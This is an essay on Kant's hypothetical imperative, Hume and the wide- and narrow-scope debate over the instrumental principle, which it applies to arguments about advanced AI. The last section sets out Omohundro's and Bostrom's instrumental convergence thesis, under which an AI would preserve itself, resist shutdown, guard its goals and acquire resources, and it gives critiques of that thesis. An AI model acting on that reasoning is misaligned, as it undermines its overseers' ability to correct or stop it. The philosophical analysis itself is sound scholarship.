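# Kant's hypothetical imperative and instrumental rationality in arguments about AI goals

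## Kant's hypothetical and categorical imperatives

A hypothetical imperative is a command of reason that applies to someone only because they have a certain end, while a categorical imperative applies to every rational being, whatever its ends. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) drew the distinction in 1785, and two opposed arguments about what rationality commits an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to want now rely on it. According to one, a capable AI agent with almost any goal will seek survival and resources, because these are useful for achieving nearly any end. According to the other, a fully rational agent must accept morality, so no AI could be perfectly rational and also indifferent to right and wrong.

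Suppose a woman saves up for a train ticket so that she can visit her brother. If she wants the visit for its own sake, it is a final goal. The savings and the ticket are instrumental goals, which she pursues because they help bring about the visit. If her brother turns up at her door, she no longer has a reason to buy the ticket. Kant calls a final goal an "end", and writers on AI often call it a "terminal goal".

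### Commands and the wills that need them

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that everything in nature follows laws, but only a rational being can act on its own conception of a law. He called this capacity a will. Human beings have a will but often use it badly. For example, someone can see clearly that they need to study tonight and go out anyway. For a will like that, whatever reason recognises as necessary is a constraint, which people express with the word "ought". Kant called a principle that constrains the will in this way a command, and the formula of the command an imperative (4:412 to 4:414 in the German Academy edition, whose page numbers are included in Allen Wood's English translation).

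A perfectly good will would be subject to the same laws but would not need commands, because it would do what reason requires of its own accord. Kant says the "ought" is out of place for God's will. For him, then, what an imperfect agent ought to do is what a perfectly rational agent would do. A theory of obligation can therefore be turned into a description of an ideal agent, but it is much less useful for predicting how an only fairly rational agent will behave.

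A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for getting something else that one wills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of telling someone who intends to go to law school to take the LSAT, the American entrance test. The command does not apply to anyone who has no end that the test would serve. "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" also contains an "if", but it is categorical because the "if" describes the situation rather than the agent's ends.

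A categorical imperative in Kant's sense must apply to everyone and also give everyone a reason to follow it, whatever their ends. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that rules of etiquette also apply to people whatever their ends, yet a person who cares nothing for manners may have no reason to follow them.

### Skill, prudence and morality

Kant sorts imperatives into rules of skill, counsels of prudence and commands of morality (4:415 to 4:417). Rules of skill tell people how to reach any end they might have, good or bad. For example, he says the doctor's precepts for curing a patient and the poisoner's precepts for killing one are "of equal worth", so far as each achieves its purpose.

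Kant also says that parents don't know which ends their children will have, so they make them learn many things that would be useful for all sorts of ends. He complains that they neglect to teach them which ends are worth having. At 4:423 he goes further and says that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all its faculties, because they serve all kinds of possible aims. This resembles the later instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that a few instrumental goals serve so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy*, find Kant's version hard to believe, because time and energy are limited and a sensible person develops some abilities and lets others go.

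Counsels of prudence concern happiness, the one end that Kant thinks we can safely presuppose in every human being. They are still hypothetical, since they recommend actions as means to that end. They are also weak, because people would have to be omniscient to know precisely what would make them happy. Wealth may bring envy and worry, and a long life may turn out to be a long misery. Experience offers only advice that works on average, such as being frugal and polite, so Kant concludes that imperatives of prudence, strictly speaking, cannot command at all.

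The moral imperative commands conduct directly, with no further aim as its condition. Kant contrasts it with rules of skill, where one can "always be rid of the precept" by giving up the aim (4:420). A would-be poisoner who loses interest in murder, for example, no longer needs the rules of poisoning. No one can escape the moral law this way, so Kant reserves the name "practical law" for it.

### Why willing an end includes willing the means

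Kant thinks the question of how a command of reason can bind anyone hardly needs discussion in the case of rules of skill. He holds that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in their power, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions" (4:417). He calls this proposition analytic, meaning that it follows from the concepts in it, as "bachelors are unmarried" does. The key concept here is willing. To will something is to think of it as an effect that I am going to produce, and so to think of myself as its cause. A cause produces its effect by some means, so in setting myself to produce the effect, I have already set myself to use whatever means it requires.

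Only the link between willing an end and willing the means to it is analytic. People have to learn which means achieve which ends, because they cannot work this out by reflecting on willing. In Kant's example, we learn from mathematics that bisecting a line reliably requires drawing two arcs from its endpoints. A person who knows this and completely wills to bisect the line also wills to draw the arcs.

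All this assumes that willing is more than wanting. At 4:394 Kant contrasts willing with "a mere wish" and describes willing as summoning up all the means in our control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality illustrates the difference with a person who would like to own a BMW but has no intention of doing the kind of job that would pay for one. Nothing is wrong with this person's reasoning. Refusing the job would be a failure of reason if they had settled on owning the car and knew that such a job was the only way to get it. An argument from an agent's ends to its means must therefore start with ends the agent has committed itself to, not just its inclinations and likings.

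Calling the claim "analytic" creates a puzzle. If willing the end simply includes willing the means, then nobody can will an end and refuse the means, and anyone who seems to do so never willed the end. But then the imperative would be pointless, since Kant thinks that imperatives apply only to wills that can fail to comply. The same entry suggests reading the claim to mean that reason requires anyone who wills the end to will the means. The condition about reason having decisive influence supports this reading. A few philosophers, including Stephen Finlay, instead accept that someone who wills the end cannot fail to will the means. Most recent discussion concerns a descendant of Kant's claim called the instrumental principle, the rule that whoever intends an end must intend the means they believe necessary for it.

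### The universal law formula

This analysis does not apply to moral commands, because they presuppose no end from which to extract the means. Kant calls the categorical imperative a synthetic a priori proposition, meaning that it adds something the concept of a will does not already contain and that no experience could establish it. Experience could not even supply a clear example, because a person who keeps a promise may be acting from respect for the moral law or from a half-conscious fear of disgrace, and no observation can rule out the fear (4:419).

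Kant first asks what a categorical imperative would have to require. Nobody can know what a hypothetical imperative requires without knowing its end. A categorical imperative doesn't depend on an end, so it can require only that a person's maxim, the principle on which they act, be fit to be a law for everyone. A maxim has roughly the form "in circumstances C, I will do A in order to bring about E". Kant's formula at 4:421 is to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law.

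Johnson and Cureton, in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, follow Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in treating the formula as a procedure. An agent first states their maxim, then recasts it as a law of nature, so that every rational agent in those circumstances acts on it. The agent next asks whether they can conceive of their maxim in a world with that law. If they can, they ask whether they could rationally will to act on it there.

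Kant's best-known example (4:422) is a man who needs to borrow money. He knows that he cannot repay it and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to do so. His maxim is to promise repayment whenever he is short of money, although he knows it will never happen. If everyone in need did the same, as a law of nature, nobody would believe such promises. People would laugh at them as empty pretence, and the man could not get a loan by making one. He would have to will both a world where his method works and a law that makes it impossible. His maxim therefore cannot be conceived as a universal law without contradiction, and so the duty not to make lying promises allows no exceptions for the sake of inclination.

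Kant objects to the lying promise because the man wants promise-keeping to remain the rule but wants an exception for himself (4:424). The objection does not depend on the lie wearing away public trust, and Kant grants that the lie might fit very well with the man's entire future welfare. The test also uses means-end reasoning, since the contradiction appears only because a lender's trust is a necessary means to the man's end.

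### Why the law should bind every rational being

Kant means "universal" literally. He writes at 4:389 that the command not to lie holds for other rational beings as well as for humans, and that moral philosophy must derive it from the concept of a rational being, not from human nature. The universal law formula does not yet show that such a command binds all rational beings. By his own account, it tells us what the moral law would be if there is one, and morality might still be a figment of the mind. In the third part of the *Groundwork*, at 4:446 to 4:448, he tries to show that the moral law does bind all rational beings.

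Kant begins by describing the will as a kind of cause that living beings have so far as they are rational. It is free if it can act without outside causes determining it. Causes operate by laws, so a free will must have a law too. That law cannot come from outside, because something else would then determine the will. The will must therefore give itself its law, which Kant calls autonomy. A will that is a law to itself acts only on maxims that can also serve as universal laws, which is exactly what the categorical imperative prescribes. Hence "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same".

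Kant argues that a being who reasons about what to do cannot see its own judgments as directed from outside, because it would then be attributing them to an impulse and not to its reason. It has to act "under the idea of freedom", and every law that would bind a free being also binds a being that must think of itself as free. Kant does not try to prove that anyone is in fact free. His definition of the will mentions living beings, but he does not rely on life in any later step. If the argument works, it applies to anything that deliberates and acts on its reasons.

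Whether Kant's argument works depends mostly on the step from a self-given law to the moral law. Johnson and Cureton ask why a will that is free of outside causes could not govern itself by non-moral principles of instrumental rationality. Kant can reply that an end that comes from inclination is an alien influence on the will (4:444). But this reply assumes that reason can supply something to act on without help from inclination, and an opponent will want an argument for that. Kant himself worried about a different problem. He admits that his reasoning appears circular, because we call ourselves free in order to think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then call ourselves subject to those laws because we are free (4:450). He answers that a rational being sees itself from two standpoints, as part of the natural world and as a member of an "intelligible" world whose laws rest on reason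 alone. A being that belonged only to the intelligible world would always act morally, but humans belong to both worlds, so the moral law is an "ought" for them.

Three years later, in *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argued in the other direction, from the moral law to freedom. He held that freedom is the condition of the moral law, and that the moral law is something "which we do know". Kleingeld (2010), in *Moral consciousness and the ‘fact of reason’*, reconstructs the reasoning. Nobody is directly conscious of being free, and we find only natural causes in experience. Our consciousness of obligation comes first. Kant imagines a man whose prince threatens to execute him unless he gives false testimony against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, and he judges this because he is aware that he ought to. Kant calls this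 awareness of the moral law, which is not derived from any earlier premise or from observation, a "fact of reason".

Many readers have found this a disappointing retreat. Ware (2014), in *Rethinking Kant's Fact of Reason*, quotes critics who call it "foot-stomping" and "moralistic bluster", and defends Kant by comparing the false-testimony case to an experiment that readers can repeat on themselves. Kleingeld argues that the reasoning is at least not circular. It starts from a belief in obligation that could still be an illusion at that point. From that belief we learn that we are free, and our freedom then confirms that the obligation is real. Scholars also disagree about how much Kant changed his mind. Schoenecker argues in *Why There Is No Fact of Reason in the Groundwork* that the new doctrine replaces the earlier proof, while Deryck Beyleveld and Marcus Düwell argue in *The Sole Fact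 of Pure Reason* (2020) that Kant never gave up the earlier view.

The difference between Kant's 1785 and 1788 arguments matters a great deal for rational beings other than humans. The earlier argument requires only that a being deliberates, while the later one assumes that the being already feels obligated and gives no independent reason to think that every possible reasoner would.

### Hume and the limits of reason

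The Scottish philosopher David Hume had denied, in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason could do any of this. In passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality discusses, he holds that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Reason, for Hume, discovers truth and falsehood, and passions and intentions can be neither true nor false because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent anything. Anyone who accepts this can argue in a few steps for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

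People often use "Humean" for the view that practical reason consists entirely in finding and taking means to one's ends. Hume's own position may be more extreme. He says that when someone chooses a useless means, the false belief behind the choice is unreasonable, not the choice itself. Several scholars, including Christine Korsgaard, conclude that he recognised no requirements of practical reason, not even a requirement to take the means to one's ends. John Broome challenges such a view with the case of a hotel guest who intends to survive a fire and knows that the only escape is through the open window, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive. The guest is plainly irrational but has no false beliefs for Hume to criticise. On Kant's account, the guest is irrational because they will an end without willing the only means to it.

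## What the instrumental principle requires

The hotel guest who sings on the windowsill while the building burns has a good end but fails to take the means to it. Someone with an appalling end can fail in the same way. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes she will do so only if she intends to kill her rival, but she does not intend to kill him. We may be glad that she doesn't, but her attitudes still do not fit together. Philosophers disagree about which rule she is breaking and whether she has any reason to obey it.

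### Coherence and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality, from which the example comes, consistently distinguishes whether the ruler's attitudes cohere from what she has reason to intend. If she came to intend the killing, her attitudes would cohere better, but hardly anyone would conclude that she ought to intend it.

The two questions can also have different answers when the agent isn't wicked. In an example of Bernard Williams's, a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He is coherent if he intends to mix it with tonic and drink it, because coherence depends on how things look to the agent. But he has no reason to drink petrol, because reasons usually depend on the facts. Coherence can also be merely local. Someone who wants health above all else might intend, out of habit, to have a cigarette. Lighting up fits that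 intention, but he would be more coherent overall if he dropped the intention.

Philosophers who think that all reasons come from desires may have to say that the ruler ought to intend the killing if power is what she most wants. Those who think that reasons come from what is valuable will deny this. The instrumental principle, understood as a rule of coherence, doesn't depend on which view is right.

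### What the principle forbids

A person violates the instrumental principle if, at a given time, she intends an end E, believes that she will achieve E only if she intends the means M at that time, and does not intend M. Kant thought that willing an end already includes willing the means, but most people in the current debate assume that someone can violate the principle in this way.

The belief has to be this specific because looser versions of the principle would count coherent people as incoherent. Suppose I intend to go to Alaska and believe that flying would get me there. I can coherently not intend to fly, since I may be planning to go by sea. So the principle should apply only if I believe that M is necessary for my end. I must also believe that intending M is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she can't do it without causing pain, but she need not intend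 the pain, because it will come whether she intends it or not. She does have to intend to use her instruments, because she won't use them otherwise.

Timing matters too. A new doctoral student believes that she will one day have to intend to submit the final paperwork, but she can reasonably wait to form that intention until the dissertation exists. Likewise, our ruler would be coherent if she thought that her guards would kill the rival without her deciding anything, or that she could put off deciding until spring.

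Doubts remain even about the exact version, because people can believe something outright without being certain of it. Suppose I believe that I'll arrive on time only if I steal my neighbour's car, which I won't do, but I also think there is a tiny chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think I can still rationally intend to arrive on time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that I may have arriving on time as a goal without strictly intending it. Genuine violations of a principle with so many conditions may be very rare, as Joseph Raz has pointed out. Other philosophers want a broader theory that also covers desires and means that are useful but not necessary. The exact principle is a minimum requirement, and most everyday choices between means depend on other principles.

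### The wide-scope and narrow-scope readings

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the ruler has gone wrong, but they disagree about where the word "requires" belongs. In what follows, I(E) stands for "you intend E", I(M) for "you intend M", B for "you believe that M is necessary for E", in the exact sense just given, and R for "rationality requires that". The arrow means "if … then", and P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false.

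Wide-scope reading: R[(I(E) and B) → I(M)]. Rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe M necessary, you intend M.

Narrow-scope reading: (I(E) and B) → R[I(M)]. If you intend E and believe M necessary, rationality requires that you intend M.

On the narrow reading, if the ruler has the end and the belief, rationality requires her to intend the killing. On the wide reading, rationality forbids only having the end and the belief without that intention. She can comply by intending the killing, by giving up power, or by ceasing to believe that the killing is necessary. Kant's remark that we can always be rid of a rule of skill by giving up the aim is compatible with both readings, because if the ruler abdicates, the narrow requirement no longer applies to her and she satisfies the wide one.

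The narrow reading causes a problem if we also assume that people ought to do what rationality requires. The ruler intends to stay in power and believes that she can do so only if she intends to kill. On the narrow reading, rationality then requires her to intend the killing, so she ought to intend it. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, because just by deciding to stay in power, she has made it true that she ought to intend a murder.

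Weakening "ought" to "has a reason" doesn't help much. Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, imagines that someone spikes your coffee with a drug that makes you believe you ought to kill yourself. That belief surely cannot create even a slight reason to intend it. Fink's example concerns intending what you believe you ought to do, but the same problem arises with ends and means. The weaker version also fails to explain a case in Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, where a visitor to a fair intends to ride the rollercoaster and knows that this means queuing, but does not intend to queue. The visitor has definitely gone wrong, but merely having some reason to intend to queue would not explain why, since we ignore outweighed reasons all the time without making a mistake.

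John Broome's solution was the wide reading, which puts the ruler's end and belief inside the requirement. The fact that she has them therefore doesn't imply a separate requirement to intend the killing. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (2011) compares this with an argument about a cat. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. The cat is on the mat, but it doesn't follow that something had to be. In the same way, we can conclude only that the ruler ought to give up her end, give up her belief, or intend the killing.

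In 1999, Broome first stated the wide principle as a claim about what we ought to do. By 2005 he preferred to say only that rationality requires it, because he had come to think it was an open question whether we always have a reason to be rational.

A defender of the narrow reading could make the same retreat and deny that the ruler ought to do what rationality requires. Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, thinks the reading is still implausible. If someone intends something obviously crazy, then comes to her senses and gives up the intention without ever intending the means, it is odd to say that she failed to do something rationality required.

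### The asymmetry objection

The wide reading treats the ruler's three options alike, and critics such as Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny think this is a mistake. If she stops believing that the killing is necessary merely because she isn't going to do it, she is deceiving herself. Forming the intention would be monstrous, but it would at least be recognisable as reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* adds that giving up an end can look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

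Way replies, in his paper on symmetry, that a person can satisfy a rational requirement without being rational. We already need this distinction for beliefs, since someone may believe what the evidence supports, but only out of wishful thinking. So besides rules about which attitudes go together, we need what Way calls basing principles, which specify when one attitude is a suitable basis for forming or dropping another. The ruler's reluctance to kill is no evidence about what it takes to keep power, so if she drops her belief on that basis, she stops violating the instrumental principle but breaks a basing principle. If she instead gives up power because she thinks murder is wrong, her basis is a good one.

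Schroeder anticipated this kind of reply and argued that it turns the wide reading back into the narrow one. His example is a person who believes that she ought to do something but doesn't intend to do it. She can resolve the conflict only by dropping the belief or forming the intention, so if a further rule forbids her to drop the belief, she has to form the intention. Way answers that a basing principle forbids dropping the belief only on bad grounds, so she may still drop it on good ones. The worry is weaker for means and ends anyway, because the ruler could still abdicate even if she had to keep her belief.

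In his paper defending the wide-scope approach, Way also offers a version of the principle that doesn't count dropping the belief as compliance: B → R[I(E) → I(M)]. If you believe that M is necessary for E, rationality requires that you intend M if you intend E. The ruler can then comply by either intending the killing or giving up power as an end. If she stops believing that the killing is necessary, the requirement no longer applies. John Brunero has also defended the wide reading against asymmetry objections, and I think his defence succeeds. The critics have found real differences between good and bad ways of changing one's mind, but the instrumental principle doesn't have to explain all of them.

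### Ends that cannot be given up

Suppose that the ruler is psychologically unable to give up her intention to stay in power, or her belief that staying in power requires the killing. She can then satisfy the wide requirement only by intending the killing. Many philosophers accept that if you ought to do something, you ought to take any step necessary for doing it. So if she ought to be coherent, it seems she ought to intend the killing after all. Kieran Setiya raises this objection, and Way gives the milder example of a smoker who cannot stop intending to smoke and must buy cigarettes in order to smoke.

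Michael Bratman tries to block the argument's first step. He thinks that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who cannot revise an end cannot govern herself with respect to it. The ruler therefore has no reason to be coherent that could give her a reason to intend the killing. Brunero has a good answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The ruler may not know that she cannot revise her end, and if she reflects carefully and decides to intend the killing, she does seem to be governing herself. On Bratman's view she would then have a reason to be coherent, and so a reason to intend the killing.

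Way's own reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason for an attitude. If a billionaire offers you a million dollars for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, the prize is a benefit of having the intention, so Way calls it a state-given reason. The fact that the toxin would make you sick concerns the drinking, so it is an object-given reason against intending to drink.

State-given reasons pass from an attitude to whatever helps you to have it, because anything that produces a beneficial attitude is itself beneficial, but object-given reasons don't pass on in this way. Way's example is Harry, who has good reason to give money to charity but can't bring himself to intend to give unless he also intends to tell his colleagues. Telling them would only annoy them, and it would come after the donation and do nothing to bring it about. Harry therefore has an object-given reason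 to intend to give but none to intend to tell, even though he can't have the first intention without the second.

According to Way, the ruler's reason not to combine her attitudes is that the killing is necessary for keeping power. He counts this reason as object-given because it is a fact about killing and power, not about the advantages of having coherent intentions. It therefore doesn't become a reason to intend the killing just because she is unable to abdicate, since she would need some reason to kill for that.

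An opponent can object that reasons for an intention normally come from reasons for the action, and ask what action this reason could come from. Way answers with the example of a show that begins in an hour, a thousand miles away, so you cannot see it. Many philosophers hold that nobody can have a reason against doing the impossible. If they are right, you have no reason against seeing the show. Yet the fact that you can't see it is still a reason not to intend to, and this reason concerns the show rather than the intention.

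Broome's later position offers a simpler escape, since it allows that there may be no "ought" to pass on. We can then say that the stuck ruler can be coherent only by intending to kill, without recommending that intention. Way resists stopping there because he would find it puzzling if rational decision had nothing essential to do with reasons, even for someone who knew all the relevant facts.

### Kolodny and Broome on states and reasoning

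Suppose a bolt of lightning knocks one of two contradictory beliefs out of my head. My beliefs are now coherent, but I haven't done anything rational. Kolodny therefore distinguishes state requirements, which forbid conflicting attitudes, from process requirements, which concern how a person should form, keep or revise attitudes. He thinks only process requirements can guide us, since they call for a response.

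Kolodny's main argument for narrow scope concerns enkrasia, which is intending to do what you believe you ought to do. Suppose a minister believes that she ought to resign but doesn't intend to. She can reason from her belief to an intention to resign, but she can't reason from the missing intention to dropping her belief, because reasoning starts from the content of an attitude and a missing intention has no content. Kolodny holds that a wide-scope requirement is genuine only if a person can reason her way out of the conflict in both directions, using only the attitudes that make it up. The minister can do so in only one direction, so he concludes that the requirement is narrow and that she must form the intention on the basis of her belief.

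Way points out that Schroeder and Kolodny mostly discuss enkrasia, but that a variant of Kolodny's test seems to rule out the wide instrumental principle too. The ruler can reason from her end and her belief to an intention to kill, but she can't reason from merely lacking that intention to giving up power. She could reason from the thought that murder is wrong, but that thought is not one of the conflicting attitudes. The narrow reading is harder to accept for means and ends than for enkrasia, because the minister at least thinks she ought to do what she is required to intend, while the ruler need not think she ought to keep her throne, let alone kill for it.

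Way rejects the test in both cases. The minister may know that she ought to resign, and the wide requirement can't depend on whether she could rationally abandon something she knows. He adds that a process requirement can also be wide. It can require her either to form the intention or to drop the belief, while the basing principles determine whether her grounds are good.

Broome replied to Kolodny that narrow requirements can contradict each other. If the minister believes both that she ought to resign and that she ought not to, the narrow version of enkrasia requires her both to intend to resign and to intend not to. The wide version does not, since she can comply by dropping one of the beliefs. The ruler could also face contradictory requirements if she were also determined to keep a promise to spare her rival.

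Kolodny (2007) replied that, if these are state requirements, the debate over scope is "sterile". The only difference between wide and narrow state requirements is then the difference between satisfying a requirement and not violating one. A ruler who abdicates satisfies the wide requirement and merely doesn't violate the narrow one, but she has done nothing wrong in either case. Kolodny thinks the contradictions only confirm this. He grants that Broome could use them against narrow process requirements, but he suggests a reply.

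Broome argued that the same combinations of attitudes are fully rational on either reading, and offered a formal proof. Fink accepts the theorem but says it leaves out some plausible requirements, such as one against intending something you know will lead you to an attitude that rationality forbids. If such requirements are included, a person can be fully rational on the wide reading but not on the narrow one.

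### Reasons to be rational

Kolodny accepts that bootstrapping is absurd, and he also thinks that some process requirements are narrow in scope. He therefore doubts that we have any reason to be rational as such. His doubt applies to every requirement of coherence, including the instrumental principle, which he discussed separately in a 2008 paper.

Way has further arguments that don't depend on narrow scope. Coherence doesn't always help us achieve what we ought to, since the ruler could become coherent by intending a murder and achieve nothing she ought to. A general tendency to be coherent may pay off over a lifetime, but a reason to have a tendency is not a reason to act on it every time. The same objection applies to the idea that nobody could have intentions without some tendency to take the means. Finally, one might value coherence for its own sake, but Kolodny, whom Way quotes, finds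 it "outlandish" to put "psychic tidiness" alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

Several philosophers have offered other reasons. Bratman appeals to self-governance. In later work, Way points to the attention and effort a person wastes on an end while not intending a necessary means to it. This seems right about most abandoned projects, but the waste is small and would be easily outweighed, so it hardly explains why means-end incoherence is always a failure.

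If Kolodny is right, we need to explain why an accusation of irrationality feels like a criticism. He says it points people to what they already think they have reason to do. This fits the minister, who believes she ought to resign. It fits the ruler less directly, since she may have no view about whether she ought to stay in power. Kolodny's account also needs to say that someone with conflicting intentions should work out which attitude to change and then follow her own judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with a woman who knows she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss. Instead, she forms an intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for killing him. She has acted against her own judgment but escaped one kind of incoherence, and Kolodny's account has trouble explaining what she got right.

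In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), Raz doubts that instrumental rationality is a distinct kind of rationality. A would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to buy poison by making someone's death his goal. Raz argues that we have reason to take the means to whatever is worth doing, whether or not it is one of our ends. For example, a mother who cares only about her career still has reason to buy food for her two-year-old. Rippon objects that this makes it hard to say what is wrong with people who bungle bad ends. A murderer who carefully obtains the poison he needs is clever, and one who never gets round to buying it is obtuse, although neither has any reason to kill. A defender of Raz can answer that the obtuse murderer's capacity to act on his intentions is defective, even though he has no reason to correct the defect by buying the poison.

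## From means-end rationality to predictions about AI goals

The best-known predictions about advanced AI assume that a very capable system would take the necessary means to its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that we can therefore foresee some of what such a system will do without knowing its goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts that he reasoned from microeconomic theory rather than from machine psychology. He thought that programmers need not put the behaviour in deliberately, and by "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

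The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the idea but not the word "drive". He pointed out that most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### The convergence argument

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He deliberately leaves out the ability to tell which ends are worth having. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. This indifference may be irrational, but the man may still plan brilliantly, and Bostrom mainly wants to know what powerful systems would do.

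His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some conditions would raise the chance of achieving most final goals in most situations.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent recognises that these conditions would help with its own goal.
3. An agent that recognises this tends to pursue them.
4. So many intelligent agents will tend to pursue the same few things, even if their final goals are very different.

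An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it can have a reason to preserve itself even if it does not value its own existence. Bostrom concludes only that such agents would care about surviving "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions, and there are clear exceptions, such as an agent whose only goal is to stop existing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve all of them together. For example, if a system wants to keep a hospital's records in order and also wants to obey the hospital's managers, resisting the managers' attempt to shut it down would serve the first goal but work against the second.

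The argument that agents would seek resources is similar. An advanced agent could turn matter, energy and computing power into almost anything it wanted. Bostrom thinks self-replicating space probes would make resources very easy to acquire, because one successful launch could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, as long as nothing else it could do had higher expected utility. Bostrom makes exceptions for agents that lack the necessary technology and for latecomers whose rivals have already taken everything. His list of instrumental goals also includes better technology and greater intelligence for the agent itself.

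### Helpful means and expected utility

The instrumental principle gives this argument limited support, because it covers only means that the agent believes necessary. Most of the things on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals are helpful but not necessary. For example, a second power station might help a paperclip factory, but the factory can meet its quota without one.

The convergence argument therefore needs expected utility. An agent gives each possible outcome a number for how well it satisfies the agent's goals, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability given a certain act, and adds up the results. It then chooses the act with the highest total. Suppose our factory's only goal is to meet its quota, and it has a 90% chance of doing so. A second power station would raise that chance to 95%, but there is a 10% chance that building it would wreck the production line and make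 the factory miss the quota. Trying to build the station therefore gives the factory a 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, chance of meeting its quota, so it should not try, even though it would be better off with the station.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis confuses whether a means would be useful to an agent with whether the agent would pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. Some people answer that a superintelligence could pursue any means with few drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about what the agent wants. This reply seems only partly right. How much an agent minds spending an hour depends on its desires, but greater ability reduces the hours needed and the risk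 of failure for an agent with almost any goal.

Bostrom's argument also turns a norm into a prediction. Recognising a means is not enough to make someone take it, as the example of the guest on the windowsill shows. Kant could move from "ought" to "will" only for a perfectly rational being. Bostrom bases his prediction on intelligence, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to see its instrumental reasons and act on them. But he allows that a superintelligent agent might not be fully instrumentally rational in every domain. The prediction's accuracy for a particular system depends on how closely that system's behaviour resembles expected utility maximisation.

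### Keeping the same goal

Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, follows from the same reasoning. An agent is more likely to promote its present final goal in the future if it still has that goal, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to that goal. It will still want to revise its instrumental goals whenever it learns something new. Bostrom thinks that goal preservation is in a sense more fundamental than survival for software, since a program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy.

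*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates this with a superintelligent paperclip maximiser that considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for judging the change is whether switching would lead to more paperclips, which it normally wouldn't.

Bostrom lists four kinds of exception:

- An agent may want others to trust it, and so adopt keeping its agreements as a final goal and let them verify this.
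- Others may care what its goals are and reward or punish it accordingly. The paper on the paperclip maximiser imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation, on terms that make switching the better choice for paperclips.
- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal may be expensive to store and so unlikely to matter that deleting it is worthwhile.

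Gallow also describes an agent that wants only to push the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing that button changes its only goal to pushing the right-hand one, and pushing the right-hand one changes the goal back. The agent gets the most left-hand pushes by letting its goal change repeatedly.

In all these cases, the agent gives up its goal because doing so best serves that goal. The cases support Bostrom's account of how such an agent decides, but they show that goal preservation is only a tendency. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents a stronger argument, that an agent fixated on maximising its utility function would never choose an action it predicted would alter the function, but the kidnapped paperclip maximiser is a counterexample.

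### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis is about means-rationality. Suppose an agent has a goal on Monday, takes the means to it that day, and abandons it that night. On Tuesday the agent no longer takes those means, but it no longer has the goal either. It therefore never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

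They rely on the wide-scope reading, on which an AI that stops wanting paperclips complies with the instrumental principle, as the ruler does when she abdicates. The narrow reading would not help their opponents much, since it doesn't condemn her either. Opponents also can't simply appeal to a rule against changing one's mind. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, notes that the stock examples of rational requirements concern attitudes a person has at the same time, and that it isn't obvious whether any genuine requirements link attitudes at different times. Ferrero (2014), in *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, argues that any rational pressures linking attitudes over time have a limited scope.

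The obvious reply is that the agent is irrational on Monday night, when it decides to drop the goal. It still has the goal then, and it can see that dropping it will leave the goal unachieved. Keeping the goal is a means to achieving it, often a necessary one, so the agent is rejecting a means to an end it still has. Similarly, a sailor who intends to reach port next week is irrational tonight if she throws her only compass overboard.

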